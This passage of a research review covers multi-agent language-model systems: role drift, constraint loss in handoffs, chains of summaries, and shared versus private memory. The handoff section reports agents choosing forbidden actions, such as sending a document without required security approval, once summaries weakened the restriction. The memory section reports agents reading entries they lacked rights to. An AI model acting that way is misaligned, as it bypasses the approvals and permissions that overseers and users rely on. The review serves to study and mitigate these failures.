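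The sessions took place between a person and an agent, so they cannot show whether one agent adopts another's aims. After a real session, models scored near the top of the scale on questions about their identity, so they did not stop presenting themselves as AI assistants. Under the training explanation, an agent playing a customer slides back toward the manner of an assistant, but these models moved away from that manner and expressed more opinions. The gap was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterward, so it does not seem to be a slip that grows through feedback. The sessions also do not test the role-label explanation, because they had no second assistant to mislabel.

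The measured size of the drift depends on the judge. Five families of judge models disagreed even on whether the average gap was positive, and their pooled estimate was about 1 percent of the scale, but they agreed on which tested models drifted more. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 almost none, so a finding about one model's register may not carry over to another. One short reminder of how an assistant should answer restored the usual register in nearly all the models tested.

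### A direct test of hidden and shortened text

The hotel negotiations from the echoing study would suit a direct test, because it is easy to recognize when a customer agent starts to speak for the hotel. Before each customer agent turn, software would rewrite the hotel agent's earlier messages in one of five ways. The customer agent would always read its own messages and the hotel agent's latest message unchanged. The hotel agent would always read the unedited history.

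| Version | What the customer reads of the hotel's earlier messages | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Every message, correctly labeled | This is the baseline |
| Mislabeled text | Every message, under the customer's own label | More echoing than with full text would point to ambiguous labels |
| Neutral paraphrase | The same facts at the same length, in plain third-person statements | Less echoing than with full text would point to imitation of the wording |
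| Summary | The same facts in the same plain style, at about a tenth of the length | Less echoing than with the paraphrase would point to the amount of text |
| Unrelated text | Messages from a different hotel conversation, at the same length | Less echoing than with full text would point to what this partner wrote |

Most of the design is about keeping the versions comparable. Every version should include a short list of the current offer's terms, so that a customer does not fail only because the price is missing from its context. Removing the assistant's turns altogether reduced success to 0 percent in a tool-use test in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, where those turns held the only record of what the tools had returned. The paraphrases also need checking, since the model that writes them reads the hotel's messages. If people can guess from a paraphrase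 which side wrote the original, some of the hotel's stance has survived.

If a paraphrase works as well as a summary, designers could keep an agent in its role without leaving anything out. If only the summary helps, they have to accept some loss of information. If echoing continues in every version, including the unrelated text, the most likely cause is the trained habit of acting as an assistant. To test the feedback explanation, the researchers could repeat the full-text version with prerecorded hotel replies, so that the hotel could not adapt to the customer's slips.

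The test does not have to be large. Suppose echoing occurs in 30 percent of conversations with full text and in 15 percent with summaries. The number of conversations that each version needs is approximately

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates. The value 1.96 sets a 5 percent risk of finding a difference that does not exist, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does. With rates of 0.30 and 0.15, *n* is about 120, or 600 conversations for all five versions. The echoing study ran more than four times as many. Correcting for four separate comparisons with the full text raises the number to about 170 per version, and detecting a fall from 30 to only 20 percent takes about 290.

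An unreliable judge would increase the required sample just as much. If an AI judge caught 86 percent of real echoes and flagged 15 percent of clean conversations, roughly the error rates implied by Luo and Laban's figures, true rates of 30 and 15 percent would be measured as 36 and 26 percent. Each version would again need about 290 conversations. Having two people read all 600 conversations without knowing which version each came from would avoid this problem.

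The choice of model also matters. If a model echoes as rarely as GPT-5 did, detecting a drop in its echo rate from 6 to 3 percent would take about 750 conversations per version, so a small pilot should come first.

For cooperating agents, a reviewer version of the experiment would be more informative than the hotel version. Researchers could plant one unsupported claim in each of 120 draft reports, give the reviewer the drafter's transcript in each of the five forms, and count how often it misses the claim. If it misses 30 percent with the full transcript and 15 percent with a summary, the same sample size is enough. The reviewer would need to be able to catch every planted error from the draft and its sources alone. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether it missed a claim because it lacked information or because it had lost its role.

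## What summaries lose, at one handoff and over many

Shortening its partners' text may keep the reviewer in its role, but it can also remove the fact that would expose a false claim in the water report. Several experiments from 2026 measure how much information is lost in a single handoff and over a chain of handoffs.

### When a requirement becomes advice

Some losses are hard to notice because the summary still mentions the topic. In one office task in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, an agent has to send out a document about a vendor before a deadline. Company policy requires a security review first, and the approval is missing. The reviewing agent notices this, but the handoff describes the approval as a formality that someone will complete later and that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway.

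The researchers invented a set of such tasks, each with a restriction, someone who can lift it, and a permitted alternative, such as requesting approval. Six model configurations worked through them in 1,296 runs, and in every run the reviewing agent correctly identified the restriction. A writer then produced the handoff under conditions that encouraged one of five kinds of rewording.

A handoff preserves the restriction if it still requires what is missing to be resolved before the action is taken. It deactivates the restriction if it drops a necessary part or turns the requirement into a remark, a later check or someone else's responsibility. The researchers also recorded whether the next agent chose an action that the task forbids. The table gives the strongest version of each rewording, with 95 percent intervals.

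| Rewording | What happens to the restriction | Deactivated | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression over several steps | Shortening removes parts of it or leaves only a caveat | 97.2% (93.3–100.0) | 31.9% (25.0–37.5) |
| Passing on responsibility | A named duty becomes a check the next agent may make | 76.7% (70.0–82.3) | 60.8% (56.0–65.7) |
| Repeated agreement | Several remarks that the risk is low drown it out | 76.4% (71.9–80.6) | 33.3% (28.9–37.2) |
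| Putting the plan first | A reason to stop becomes a small change to ongoing work | 65.3% (56.7–75.0) | 29.2% (21.9–35.4) |
| Citing a precedent | An earlier approval stands in for the missing one | 38.3% (32.4–44.4) | 24.2% (20.8–27.8) |

When the software passed the restriction on directly, every handoff preserved it and no agent chose a forbidden action. Milder one-step rewordings deactivated the restriction in 34 to 35 percent of runs.

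These rates do not measure how often restrictions weaken in ordinary work, because the conditions pushed each writer toward a particular rewording. A single model response simulated the successive compression steps, rather than a chain of separate agents. The next agent was also instructed to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let caveats stop it, so if it went ahead after a requirement had become a caveat, it was partly following instructions.

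Length alone does not explain the damage. Compression that kept the original record's structure deactivated 27.8 percent of restrictions and led to no forbidden actions. Most of the other rewordings add a partner's attitude to the facts, such as that the deadline matters, that everyone agrees, or that someone else will check.

Checking only the final actions can also miss damage from a handoff. In a separate comparison of 48 runs per version, a light summary deactivated a quarter of the restrictions but led to no forbidden actions. A normal handoff deactivated all of them, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 54.2 percent of runs.

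The researchers then repaired 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and gave each to two versions of the next agent. Without repairs, the agent recognized the restriction in 6.2 percent of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2 percent. When the repairs restored the instruction to stop, the missing condition, the responsible person and the permitted alternative, the agent recognized the restriction in 99.2 percent of runs and never chose a forbidden action. In a related test, restoring only the instruction to stop also ended the forbidden actions, but restoring only the missing condition, such as "approval is missing", left them in 73.4 percent of runs.

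Changing the next agent's instructions worked almost as well. When the researchers left the damaged handoffs alone but told the agent to check for visible authorization, the rate of forbidden actions fell to 1.6 percent. However, another agent that read the same handoffs without that instruction would still risk taking forbidden actions.

### Taking over unfinished code

Work on real software gives a less alarming picture of a single handoff. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki ran the model Qwen3.6-27B on 75 of the harder problems in SWE-bench Verified. They interrupted each run at up to three points, for a total of 181 handoffs: after the first change to the code, the first test result and the first change following a failed test. At each handoff, a new agent received the original problem and the code as the first agent left it. Beyond that, it received either nothing, the first agent's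 full transcript, a free-form summary or notes in fixed fields. A model wrote the summary and filled in some of the fields from the full log.

In 61 of the handoffs, the interrupted code already passed the official tests, so the new agent only had to avoid breaking it. The table shows the share solved among the 110 handoffs with work left to do, then the median number of steps over all 181. A step is one model action or one tool result.

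| New agent | Code only | Full transcript | Summary | Fixed fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.6%, 99 | 27.3%, 41 | 28.2%, 53 | 26.4%, 55 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.3%, 49 | 23.6%, 21 | 15.5%, 33 | 16.4%, 39 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 13.6%, 175 | 24.5%, 73 | 16.4%, 123 | 20.9%, 125 |

Any account of the earlier work saved effort. Agents that received only the code had to work out why the first agent had changed a file and which tests it had run. The researchers call this extra work handoff debt. Summaries reduced the number of steps by 30 to 46 percent, and full transcripts reduced it by 57 to 59 percent. The savings persisted when the researchers repeated 40 of the handoffs three times each.

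How well the summary worked, measured by problems solved, depended on the new agent's model. Qwen did as well with the summary as with the transcript, while Gemma and Devstral did clearly worse. Gemma solved two fewer unfinished problems with a summary than with only the code, but a difference of that size could be chance, since one problem is worth 0.9 points. Over all 181 handoffs, all three models did better with the transcript than with only the code by a statistically reliable margin, but only Devstral did so with the notes.

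The transcript made the opening prompt longer, with a median of 87,000 characters compared with about 10,000 for either kind of notes. But it roughly halved total token use, because the new agent had less to rediscover.

In individual runs, some notes gave the general story but left out the exact test command or a warning. In other runs, the new agent trusted and followed a mistaken interpretation in the notes, even though the prompt called them historical evidence that needed checking. Agents given the transcript sometimes spent effort separating abandoned attempts from useful findings. Only the agent with the transcript solved one problem, while another was solved only by the agent whose notes had fixed fields, because those notes named the bug, the relevant test and what was uncertain about the partial fix.

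### What a chain of summaries can and cannot keep

A long project may need many handoffs, and each summary may draw only on the one before it. Information theory sets a limit on such chains. Let *X* be the original record, *S₁* a summary of it and *S₂* a summary written from *S₁* alone. The mutual information *I(X; S)* measures how much reading *S* reduces a reader's uncertainty about *X*. The data processing inequality states that

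*I(X; S₂) ≤ I(X; S₁)*

In words, a summary made only from the last summary cannot hold more about the original than that summary did. The proof counts what both summaries reveal together in two ways:

*I(X; S₁) + I(X; S₂ | S₁) = I(X; S₂) + I(X; S₁ | S₂)*

The term *I(X; S₂ | S₁)* is the information about *X* that the second summary adds to the first. It is zero because the second writer saw only the first summary. The last term, *I(X; S₁ | S₂)*, cannot be negative, so *I(X; S₂)* cannot exceed *I(X; S₁)*.

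Because the sign is "less than or equal to", a summary can keep all the information in the one before it, as a word-for-word copy does. But later writers cannot recover what an earlier summary lost. If the researcher's summary leaves out the nitrate reading, they cannot restore it, however careful they are. This holds only while the writers have no other source. *ConCise* (2026), which applies the inequality to agents that search in several rounds, has to assume that later searches do not find the same facts again. An agent that reopens the page about the well can put the reading back.

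Losses compound over a chain of handoffs and across the constraints in each one. If a constraint survives each handoff with probability 0.9, it survives five with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If a single handoff carries ten constraints and each survives with probability 0.95, all ten survive with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. All ten survive five such handoffs with probability 0.95⁵⁰, about 0.08. To raise that to 0.9, each constraint would have to survive each handoff with probability 0.998.

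With each handoff, the absence of a constraint from the summary also becomes weaker evidence that none existed. Suppose half of all tasks require approval, and each handoff drops an existing requirement one time in ten but never invents one. If an agent sees no requirement after one handoff, there is a 9 percent chance that one existed. After five handoffs, the chance is 29 percent.

These calculations assume that constraints are lost independently of one another, but a careless writer may drop many at once. *QueenBee* (2026), a study of how groups of agents should be connected, describes a failed run in which five agents passed lists of tasks along a chain. One agent left out all ten tasks it had received. Another left out 66 accumulated tasks and sent only its own 24. The log showed no lost messages because every message had arrived. If one handoff in twenty loses all ten constraints and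 the others lose none, each constraint still survives a handoff with probability 0.95, and so does the whole set. Failures are then rarer than they would be with independent losses, but each one loses far more.

Psychologists studied chains of retelling long before language models existed. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, traces the method to Frederic Bartlett's 1932 book *Remembering*. In later theoretical work, Griffiths and Kalish predict that when each learner sees only the previous learner's output, the content drifts toward what the learners already expected. In a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues, however, groups of eight people played unfamiliar video games one after another, each leaving a message for the next, and improved about as fast as individuals who could keep playing. Similar tests with language models, often named after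 the children's game of telephone, include work by Perez and colleagues on what texts turn into after repeated retelling, and by Mohamed and colleagues on distortion in chains of translations.

### Rules that take several attempts to learn

Liu adapted the video game experiment to AI agents. He built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules that the agent has to work out by trying things. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are set correctly and the agent has made one further move first. If the agent doesn't complete the operation within three moves, everything stops.

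An attempt, which Liu calls a life, ends when the agent runs out of moves, breaks a fatal rule or reaches the goal, and is scored from 0 to 5 marks. The rules stay the same from one life to the next, but the layout and starting values change, so knowing the rules helps in later lives and memorizing a route does not. Each world has a note by its designer that states all the rules in at most 300 characters. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached the goal in 0.6 percent of lives without a note and 95.8 percent with the designer's note. A low score therefore reflects missing knowledge rather than an inability to play.

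Liu compared two ways of playing eight lives. In one, a single agent played them all and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played one life each, and each wrote a note of at most 300 characters for the next, based only on the note it had received and its own life. The table shows average marks in lives 5 to 8, next to the score of an agent with no information.

| Model | No information | Chain of notes | One agent, full history | Loss, with 95% interval |
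|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 0.44 (0.24–0.66) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 0.64 (0.31–0.96) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 0.67 (0.45–0.89) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 0.59 (0.35–0.84) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 0.26 (0.07–0.46) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 0.43 (0.20–0.65) |

DeepSeek played only 31 of the worlds. In the chain, each of the six models lost between 19 and 48 percent of what it gained from its own history. For four models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did in its fourth life. For the other two, it matched the single agent's score after 2.5 or 3 lives.

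The chain differs from the single agent in three ways: a new agent plays each life, the past shrinks to 300 characters, and each note builds on the previous note. Liu added two more chains to separate these effects. In one, each new agent received the complete record of earlier lives and no note. In the other, each new agent received only a 300-character note, but the agent that wrote the note could consult the complete record. With *M* for the score of the single agent, *F* for the chain with full records, *C* for the chain whose writers could consult them and *R* for the ordinary chain, the loss splits exactly:

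*M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)*

The three parts are the losses from changing the agent, compressing once and compressing repeatedly. Liu measured them for three models, testing each on the ten worlds where it had lost the most.

| Model | Total loss in marks | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
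| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

A fresh agent with the full record did about as well as the original agent, and GPT-6 Astra's fresh agents did slightly better. In the two stronger models, most of the performance loss came from writing summaries of summaries. Letting the agent writing the note read the record, while keeping the note the same length, recovered 70 percent of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82 percent for GPT-6 Astra. It recovered only 40 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra, where a single compression accounted for at least as much of the loss.

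The ten-world figures probably overstate how much consulting the record helps. Choosing the worlds with the largest losses also selects worlds where the ordinary chain happened to play badly, and new runs there would tend to score better whatever the method. On all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks it had lost, or about 61 percent. Consulting the record removes most of the loss in the stronger models, but not all of it.

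Asking for a better note did not help. On its ten worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 in the ordinary chain, 1.98 when asked to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when asked to list what was confirmed, ruled out and open. Raising the note limit to 1,500 characters lifted the ordinary chain's score to 3.83, above the 3.47 the same model reached with 300-character notes written from the record. Liu thinks longer notes help because they have room for raw observations as well as conclusions.

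He also graded the notes fact by fact, using a model that read only the note and answered questions about the rules. A correct fact in one note was still correct in the next 89 percent of the time for GPT-6.1 Sol and 87 percent for GPT-6 Astra, close to the 0.9 in the arithmetic above. Agents also discovered facts, so the notes did not lose everything. For GPT-6.1 Sol, a missing fact appeared in the next note 14 percent of the time. At those rates, the share of correct facts would level off at about 56 percent, where gains balance losses. The actual share stopped rising at about 50 percent, whereas the designer's notes contain every fact in the same space.

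The losses were concentrated in worlds that took several lives to understand. In the 13 worlds that GPT-6.1 Sol solved within two lives when it kept its history, the chain lowered its score by 0.03 marks. In the 23 that it solved after the fourth life or never, the drop was 1.01 marks. Liu attributes this to the fact that a note contains what its writer has worked out. A rule that takes several lives to see is at first only a set of scattered observations, and a writer that doesn't know they matter leaves them out.

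The same could happen in the water case if three researchers each read ten of the thirty documents and passed on a short note. The first reads the company's report and writes down 18 percent, but leaves out a footnote about leaks on customers' pipes because it doesn't seem important yet. The second finds the regulator's figure of 27 percent and can't tell why the two differ. Either researcher could have explained the difference if they had read both documents.

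Liu's worlds are small and artificial, his models come from two companies, and his code is not public. He does not claim that losses in real work would be the same size. His result concerns knowledge that agents had to discover, which is harder to pass on than facts someone has already stated.

### Copying facts and copying errors

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested that easier task. Software generated short briefs with twelve facts each, such as who owns a task, a deadline or a forbidden action. An agent read the brief and restated all of it in a set format. The next agent saw only that message and did the same, for six handoffs. The formats were free prose, prose with an instruction to keep every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, and three structured forms. One structured form used JSON, a common data format, with six fixed headings, such as people and quantities.

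With DeepSeek V4 Flash doing the copying, a reader could still answer at least 97.3 percent of questions about the facts after six handoffs in every format. Most of the small loss occurred when the first agent converted the brief, and later agents copied the result faithfully. Prose with the copying instruction kept every fact and used about a quarter fewer tokens than JSON. Asking each agent to analyze the brief before passing it on made messages 24 to 53 percent longer but had no measurable effect on accuracy.

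Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much weaker model, lost far more. The table shows the share of facts that its messages kept word for word, and illustrates each format with the leakage figure.

| Format | How it might record the leakage figure | After one handoff | After six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with copying instruction | Leakage is 27 percent, by the regulator's count. | 94.7% | 81.5% |
| JSON with fixed headings | An entry of 27 percent under "quantities" | 84.2% | 80.0% |
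| Free prose | The city loses 27 percent of its water. | 87.3% | 70.7% |
| Three-part lines | city, leakage, 27 percent | 83.0% | 64.5% |
| Named values | leakage_percent: 27 | 72.5% | 59.3% |

When recall was tested with questions instead of exact wording, the weaker model scored 61 to 82 percent after six handoffs. If the losses were spread evenly, about 92 to 97 percent of the facts survived each handoff, compared with at least 99.5 percent for the stronger model. The weaker model had trouble converting prose into JSON, but it lost few facts once they were in that format. Zeng suggests that fixed headings give each fact a stable place, and he advises choosing a format that suits the weakest model in the chain.

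To see what happens to mistakes, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third handoff and let the weak model continue. The wrong name was still in the message after the sixth handoff in 83 to 100 percent of chains, depending on the format. Correct names survived about as often in unaltered chains. The wrong name did not clearly damage the other eleven facts. Nothing in the brief could have revealed the right name, so this experiment does not show whether agents would notice an error that contradicts another fact. In Liu's chains, agents could in principle check a note against the world, but the two strongest models corrected a false statement in the next note only 16 and 20 percent of the time.

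Zeng's strong model lost far less information than Liu's chains because its task was to copy stated facts, with no limit on length. Handoffs that shorten or reinterpret their material are harder. Zeng also cites *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026), in which the accuracy of a chain of delegated decisions fell from 90.7 to 22.5 percent over five stages. He attributes such collapses to stages that transform the content.

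### Reducing the loss

Most of the loss in the stronger models came from summarizing summaries, so Liu recommends storing the full record outside the working context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. The agent doing the work still reads only a short note, but the writer reads much more. Over eight lives, a writer that always consults the full record reads 36 life records (1 + 2 + … + 8), while the writers in an ordinary chain read eight. In a long project, the full record may not fit in the writer's context window.

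Agents can also avoid repeated compression by never rewriting a finding. In *ConCise*, an agent answering multi-step questions adds one conclusion to a list after each search and carries the list forward word for word. By the fourth step, this cut the input by 65 percent on average. Accuracy rose by 8.4 points on average with a simple prompting method and fell by 1.1 points with a model trained to search. However, mistakes also stay in the list. Asked which of two film directors died first, one agent wrote that it could not determine the answer, repeated that conclusion in two later rounds, and ended up answering incorrectly. The same method without the list answered correctly. The paper suggests holding uncertain conclusions back or keeping the last two rounds of evidence, but does not test either.

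The repair experiment supports recording each restriction in a short, fixed entry that contains the instruction to stop, the missing condition, who can lift the restriction, and what the agent may do in the meantime. Software can copy this entry unchanged from one handoff to the next. An authorization check just before the action adds protection if the entry is lost.

Explicit instructions to pass on everything also help when the facts are already known. Zeng's copying instruction worked well with both models. In *QueenBee*, one system required its agents to label each source and copy all data without omissions. That system avoided the failure described above, although it also ran on a different model. Liu's results suggest that such instructions help little when the writer does not yet understand what matters.

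A reader can recover what a summary left out only by going back to the source. Ao and colleagues write a planner's risk of failure as *V(H) + e(H)*, where *H* is everything the planner has received, *V(H)* is the lowest risk anyone could achieve with it, and *e(H)* is the extra risk from using it badly. Thinking longer about the same reports can reduce *e(H)*, while opening another record can also reduce *V(H)*. A reviewer that rereads the handoff three times may catch a contradiction in it, but it won't find the nitrate reading that the summary omitted.

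Reports of the same length can differ in how easy they make it to go back to the original records. In an example from Ao and colleagues, a service center can handle eleven of twelve appointments and needs an outside provider for one. A specialist checking one appointment can report, with a single yes or no, either whether a particular provider is free or whether any provider is. A yes about the particular provider completes the plan at once, while a yes about any provider comes up more often and identifies which record to open. If the planner can open records, the vaguer report may be better.

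Even an agent that writes its notes from the whole record leaves facts out. On the hardest of Liu's worlds, these notes contained 47 percent of the facts for GPT-6.1 Sol and 54 percent for GPT-6 Astra, up from 24 and 40 percent in the ordinary chain. Agents in his experiment made up the remaining loss only when they read the full record themselves, which in a team would put all of the partners' text back into the reader's context window.

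## Dividing memory between agents

A team of agents can keep a full record of its work without putting all of it in every agent's context window. An agent's memory is text that software stores outside the window, in files or a database, and copies back in later. When memory is partitioned, each agent can read or write only some of that text. These limits still control what an agent can see long after its partners have finished. They matter even for a subagent that starts with an empty conversation, because its first search of a shared store may return the drafting agent's notes.

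Software usually chooses what to copy back by relevance. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, describe a system that scores each stored item *m* against the current task *q*:

*score(m, q) = rel(m, q) + imp(m)*

Here *rel* measures how close the item is to the task in meaning, and *imp* measures how useful it has been, such as the past success rate of a procedure. The highest-scoring items go into the agent's window. The score ignores who wrote an item, so keeping a partner's notes out takes a separate rule. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, write that rule as

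*w ∈ r ⟹ auth(a, s, G)*

Each memory entry has a scope, such as "this agent only" or "this team". An agent may receive an entry in a result only if the policy lets it read entries with that scope.

| Design | What agents write | Who may read it | When it enters a window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private notes | Their own findings and lessons | Only the writer | When the writer's software retrieves it |
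| Shared board | Messages and results for the team | Every agent | When an agent looks at the board |
| Store with permissions | Entries with a writer and a scope | Agents that the scope allows | When a search finds the entry and the permission check passes |
| Files passed by reference | Whole documents, data and drafts | Agents that have the name and the access rights | When an agent opens the file |

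### Private notes

When agents keep private notes, the drafter learns what the researcher found only if the researcher sends it. Agents may therefore do the same work twice. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) points out that private stores often end up holding the same memories.

An agent may also repeat a mistake that a partner has already learned to avoid. In a case from *Who Remembers What?* (2026), a coding agent failed all three attempts at a task because it kept misusing a built-in part of the Dart programming language. When the software gave it a lesson from another agent's earlier work, it passed all three.

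Private copies also become outdated. If the drafter noted the company's 18 percent leakage figure early on, the researcher's later explanation does not update that note.

### Shared boards

Agents that all read and write one shared board don't need separate copies of memory. In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), agents communicate only through the board and have no other memory. One agent looks for contradictory messages and names the agents involved. Those agents may discuss the conflict in a private space before each writes a new message. Another agent checks the quality of the messages. The need for these extra agents suggests that a shared board easily fills with clutter and conflicting claims.

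A shared board also fails if agents don't check it at the right time. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra agents interdependent tasks and a store they could all use. Every agent listed the store's contents at the start, when it was still empty, and the partner typically wrote its first entry one step later. When instructed to check again before submitting, agents read a partner's entry in 50 of 50 runs. Without that instruction, they did so in 1 of 50, and the pair almost never succeeded. A second implementation of the experiment produced the same counts.

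The opposite problem is an agent that believes everything it reads on the board. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), six agents worked through invented scenarios for six rounds, and a separate agent then answered questions using only the shared store. When the store held one false entry and no true one to contradict it, this reader repeated the falsehood in 97 to 99 percent of tests, depending on the model. It declined to answer in all 1,551 tests where the store had received nothing, so it was relying on the store rather than inventing answers.

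Having a true entry beside the false one helped the reader, which then gave only the false value in 15 percent of 160 tests and both values in another 29 percent. When there were three or more false entries beside one true entry, the reader gave only the false value in 42 percent of tests. All the tests with a true entry came from one type of scenario, in which an authoritative source later confirmed the right answer.

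Repetition can make an error look well supported. If the researcher writes that leakage is 27 percent and the drafter posts the same claim in its own words, the board seems to contain two confirmations. Li, Wang and colleagues tested rules that required two independent sources and compared wording to detect copies. The rules stopped word-for-word copies but let paraphrases through, and the reader then adopted the false claim in 65 to 72 percent of scenarios. The rules also rejected most true claims. Better ranking would not solve this because a false entry can be as relevant and recent as a true one, as *ConsistencyGate* (2026) explains. It proposes checking whether the source supports an entry before storing it.

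### Stores with permissions

Permissions let agents share some memory entries without sharing all of them. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a private and a shared store, with access rights that can differ between users and change over time. Permissions can also depend on an agent's role. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent managing a project could read a developer agent's summaries but not its raw code changes.

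Role-aware routing is less strict than permission rules. In *RCR-Router* (2025), software selects the items in a shared memory that suit each agent's role and fit a token budget. A router might give the reviewer the drafter's notes if they looked relevant to reviewing, whereas a permission rule would block them.

A permission works only if the software checks it every time an agent reads. Margalit and colleagues tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service that they helped build, and found that an agent could open another group's entries by identifier without the right to read them. The service had the agent's identity but, for these requests, checked only whether the agent belonged to the same customer organization. After a fix, it refused all 36 unauthorized requests and allowed all 36 authorized ones.

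The same tests show how a store can mishandle contradictions. When the service accepted conflicting facts from two agents, it marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases. But a filter for near-duplicates ran first and rejected 206 of the 400 writes. Some were exact duplicates that the test had generated, and others were contradictions that looked like duplicates because only one value differed. In the water case, such a filter could reject "leakage is 27 percent" as a copy of "leakage is 18 percent" and leave the company's figure uncontested.

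Recording where each entry came from worked better. MemClaw correctly identified the writer at every step in 50 chains of four notes, each derived from the one before. Such records would help with the copying problem. When Li, Wang and colleagues gave one of their rules the true record of which text came from which, it rejected every copy, including paraphrases. It still accepted false claims from a separate source, because independent sources can also be wrong.

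### Files passed by reference

A file that agents share by name, like the table in Google's toolkit, takes up almost no room in an agent's context window until the agent opens it. Agents that open the file after a correction also get the new version without anyone resending it, but agents that read it earlier still have the old version in their windows.

The agent has to know a file exists and have a reason to open it. In the GPT-6 Astra experiment, each implementation without the reminder had only one successful read, by an agent that opened an entry by name instead of listing the store. A lead agent can therefore avoid the timing problem by putting exact names in its briefs, but only for files it knows about.

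Knowing a note's name can also be enough to open it. The MemClaw gap occurred this way, so a designer who hides the drafter's notes from the reviewer's searches has to stop the reviewer from opening them by name too.

### A partner's wording in retrieved notes

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) provides the best evidence that a partner's voice can return through memory. The researchers gave an agent another agent's memory store and conversation history but kept its original persona prompt, ran the simulation for 24 hours, and then did the same in the other direction.

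Each agent began to reason in the other's words. On a scale where 1 means the same distinctive words in the same proportions, the similarity of its vocabulary to the other agent's rose from 0.01 to 0.47 in one case and to 0.22 in the other. In all the passages of reasoning examined, 45 in one case and 43 in the other, the agent sounded more like the agent whose past it had received than like itself.

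This was a much stronger intervention than retrieving a few notes. The conversation history moved with the memory, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Each agent also received the text as its own past, not as notes from a partner.

Agents repeat much of what they retrieve. Li, Wang and colleagues found that agents running on Claude Opus 5 made 8.3 claims per scenario when they could read the shared store and 2.2 when they could not. False claims stayed at about 0.5 per scenario, so reading the store mostly added repetition. The study counted claims and did not compare their wording.

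Storing facts as typed entries in a fixed format might weaken the effect. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) found that identical agents gave different answers to a personality questionnaire after they interacted. The shift persisted when the software stored verbatim conversation excerpts instead of typed entries. The paper interprets its results as a sign that typed entries steady an agent, but they did not prevent the shift. A short note is not necessarily neutral, since even compaction did not reliably restore a model's register in *ContextEcho*.

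### Comparing private, shared and mixed memory

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) compared memory designs on office tasks such as scheduling meetings and assigning work. Each agent served one employee and held facts that the others lacked. Some facts were needed for the task, while others were private or irrelevant. All the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and were instructed to put privacy first. The first number in each table cell is for teams that communicated through a coordinator, and the second is for teams whose agents contacted each other directly.

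| Memory | Messages per run | Needed facts gathered | Facts within reach of the wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7, 12.9 | 58.9%, 53.9% | 11.0%, 13.4% |
| Private | 12.3, 12.0 | 54.3%, 47.1% | 10.1%, 13.4% |
| Shared | 5.7, 3.1 | 66.4%, 68.2% | 34.8%, 34.4% |
| Private and shared | 6.1, 3.1 | 65.5%, 66.9% | 36.5%, 33.9% |

Shared memory helped agents find what they needed with far fewer messages, but it roughly tripled the share of facts that the wrong user's agents could reach. The last column includes any fact that was in a store those agents could open in at least one of three runs, whether or not they read it.

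Agents with private memory did slightly worse at gathering facts than agents with no memory. They kept only the latest message and had to condense earlier ones into notes, another case of summaries losing information. Agents with only shared memory apparently kept more of the original messages, because their context windows contained about as many facts they should not have seen as those of agents with no memory. The experiment therefore changed how much raw text agents kept as well as who could read the notes.

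Wu and colleagues found a different pattern when a team of agents carried lessons from one programming task to the next. They ran each design on 100 coding tasks with Qwen3-32B and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade the results.

| Memory | Quality of the work | Quality of communication |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 44.2 |
| Private | 49.7 | 46.7 |
| Shared | 46.8 | 46.0 |
| Private task histories, shared procedures | 46.5 | 40.3 |

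Private memory scored highest, although its half-point lead in quality over no memory could easily be due to chance. Shared memory produced worse work than no memory. Wu and colleagues think that agents retrieved lessons from other roles, so a programmer might follow a tester's procedure. They did not test this explanation, and they compared the designs on only one model and one kind of task, without error margins.

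The two results are compatible if facts help all agents but working habits mostly help the agent that formed them. The agents in *PiSAs* needed facts that only their partners had, whereas Wu and colleagues' mixed design shared procedures, which are closer to habits.

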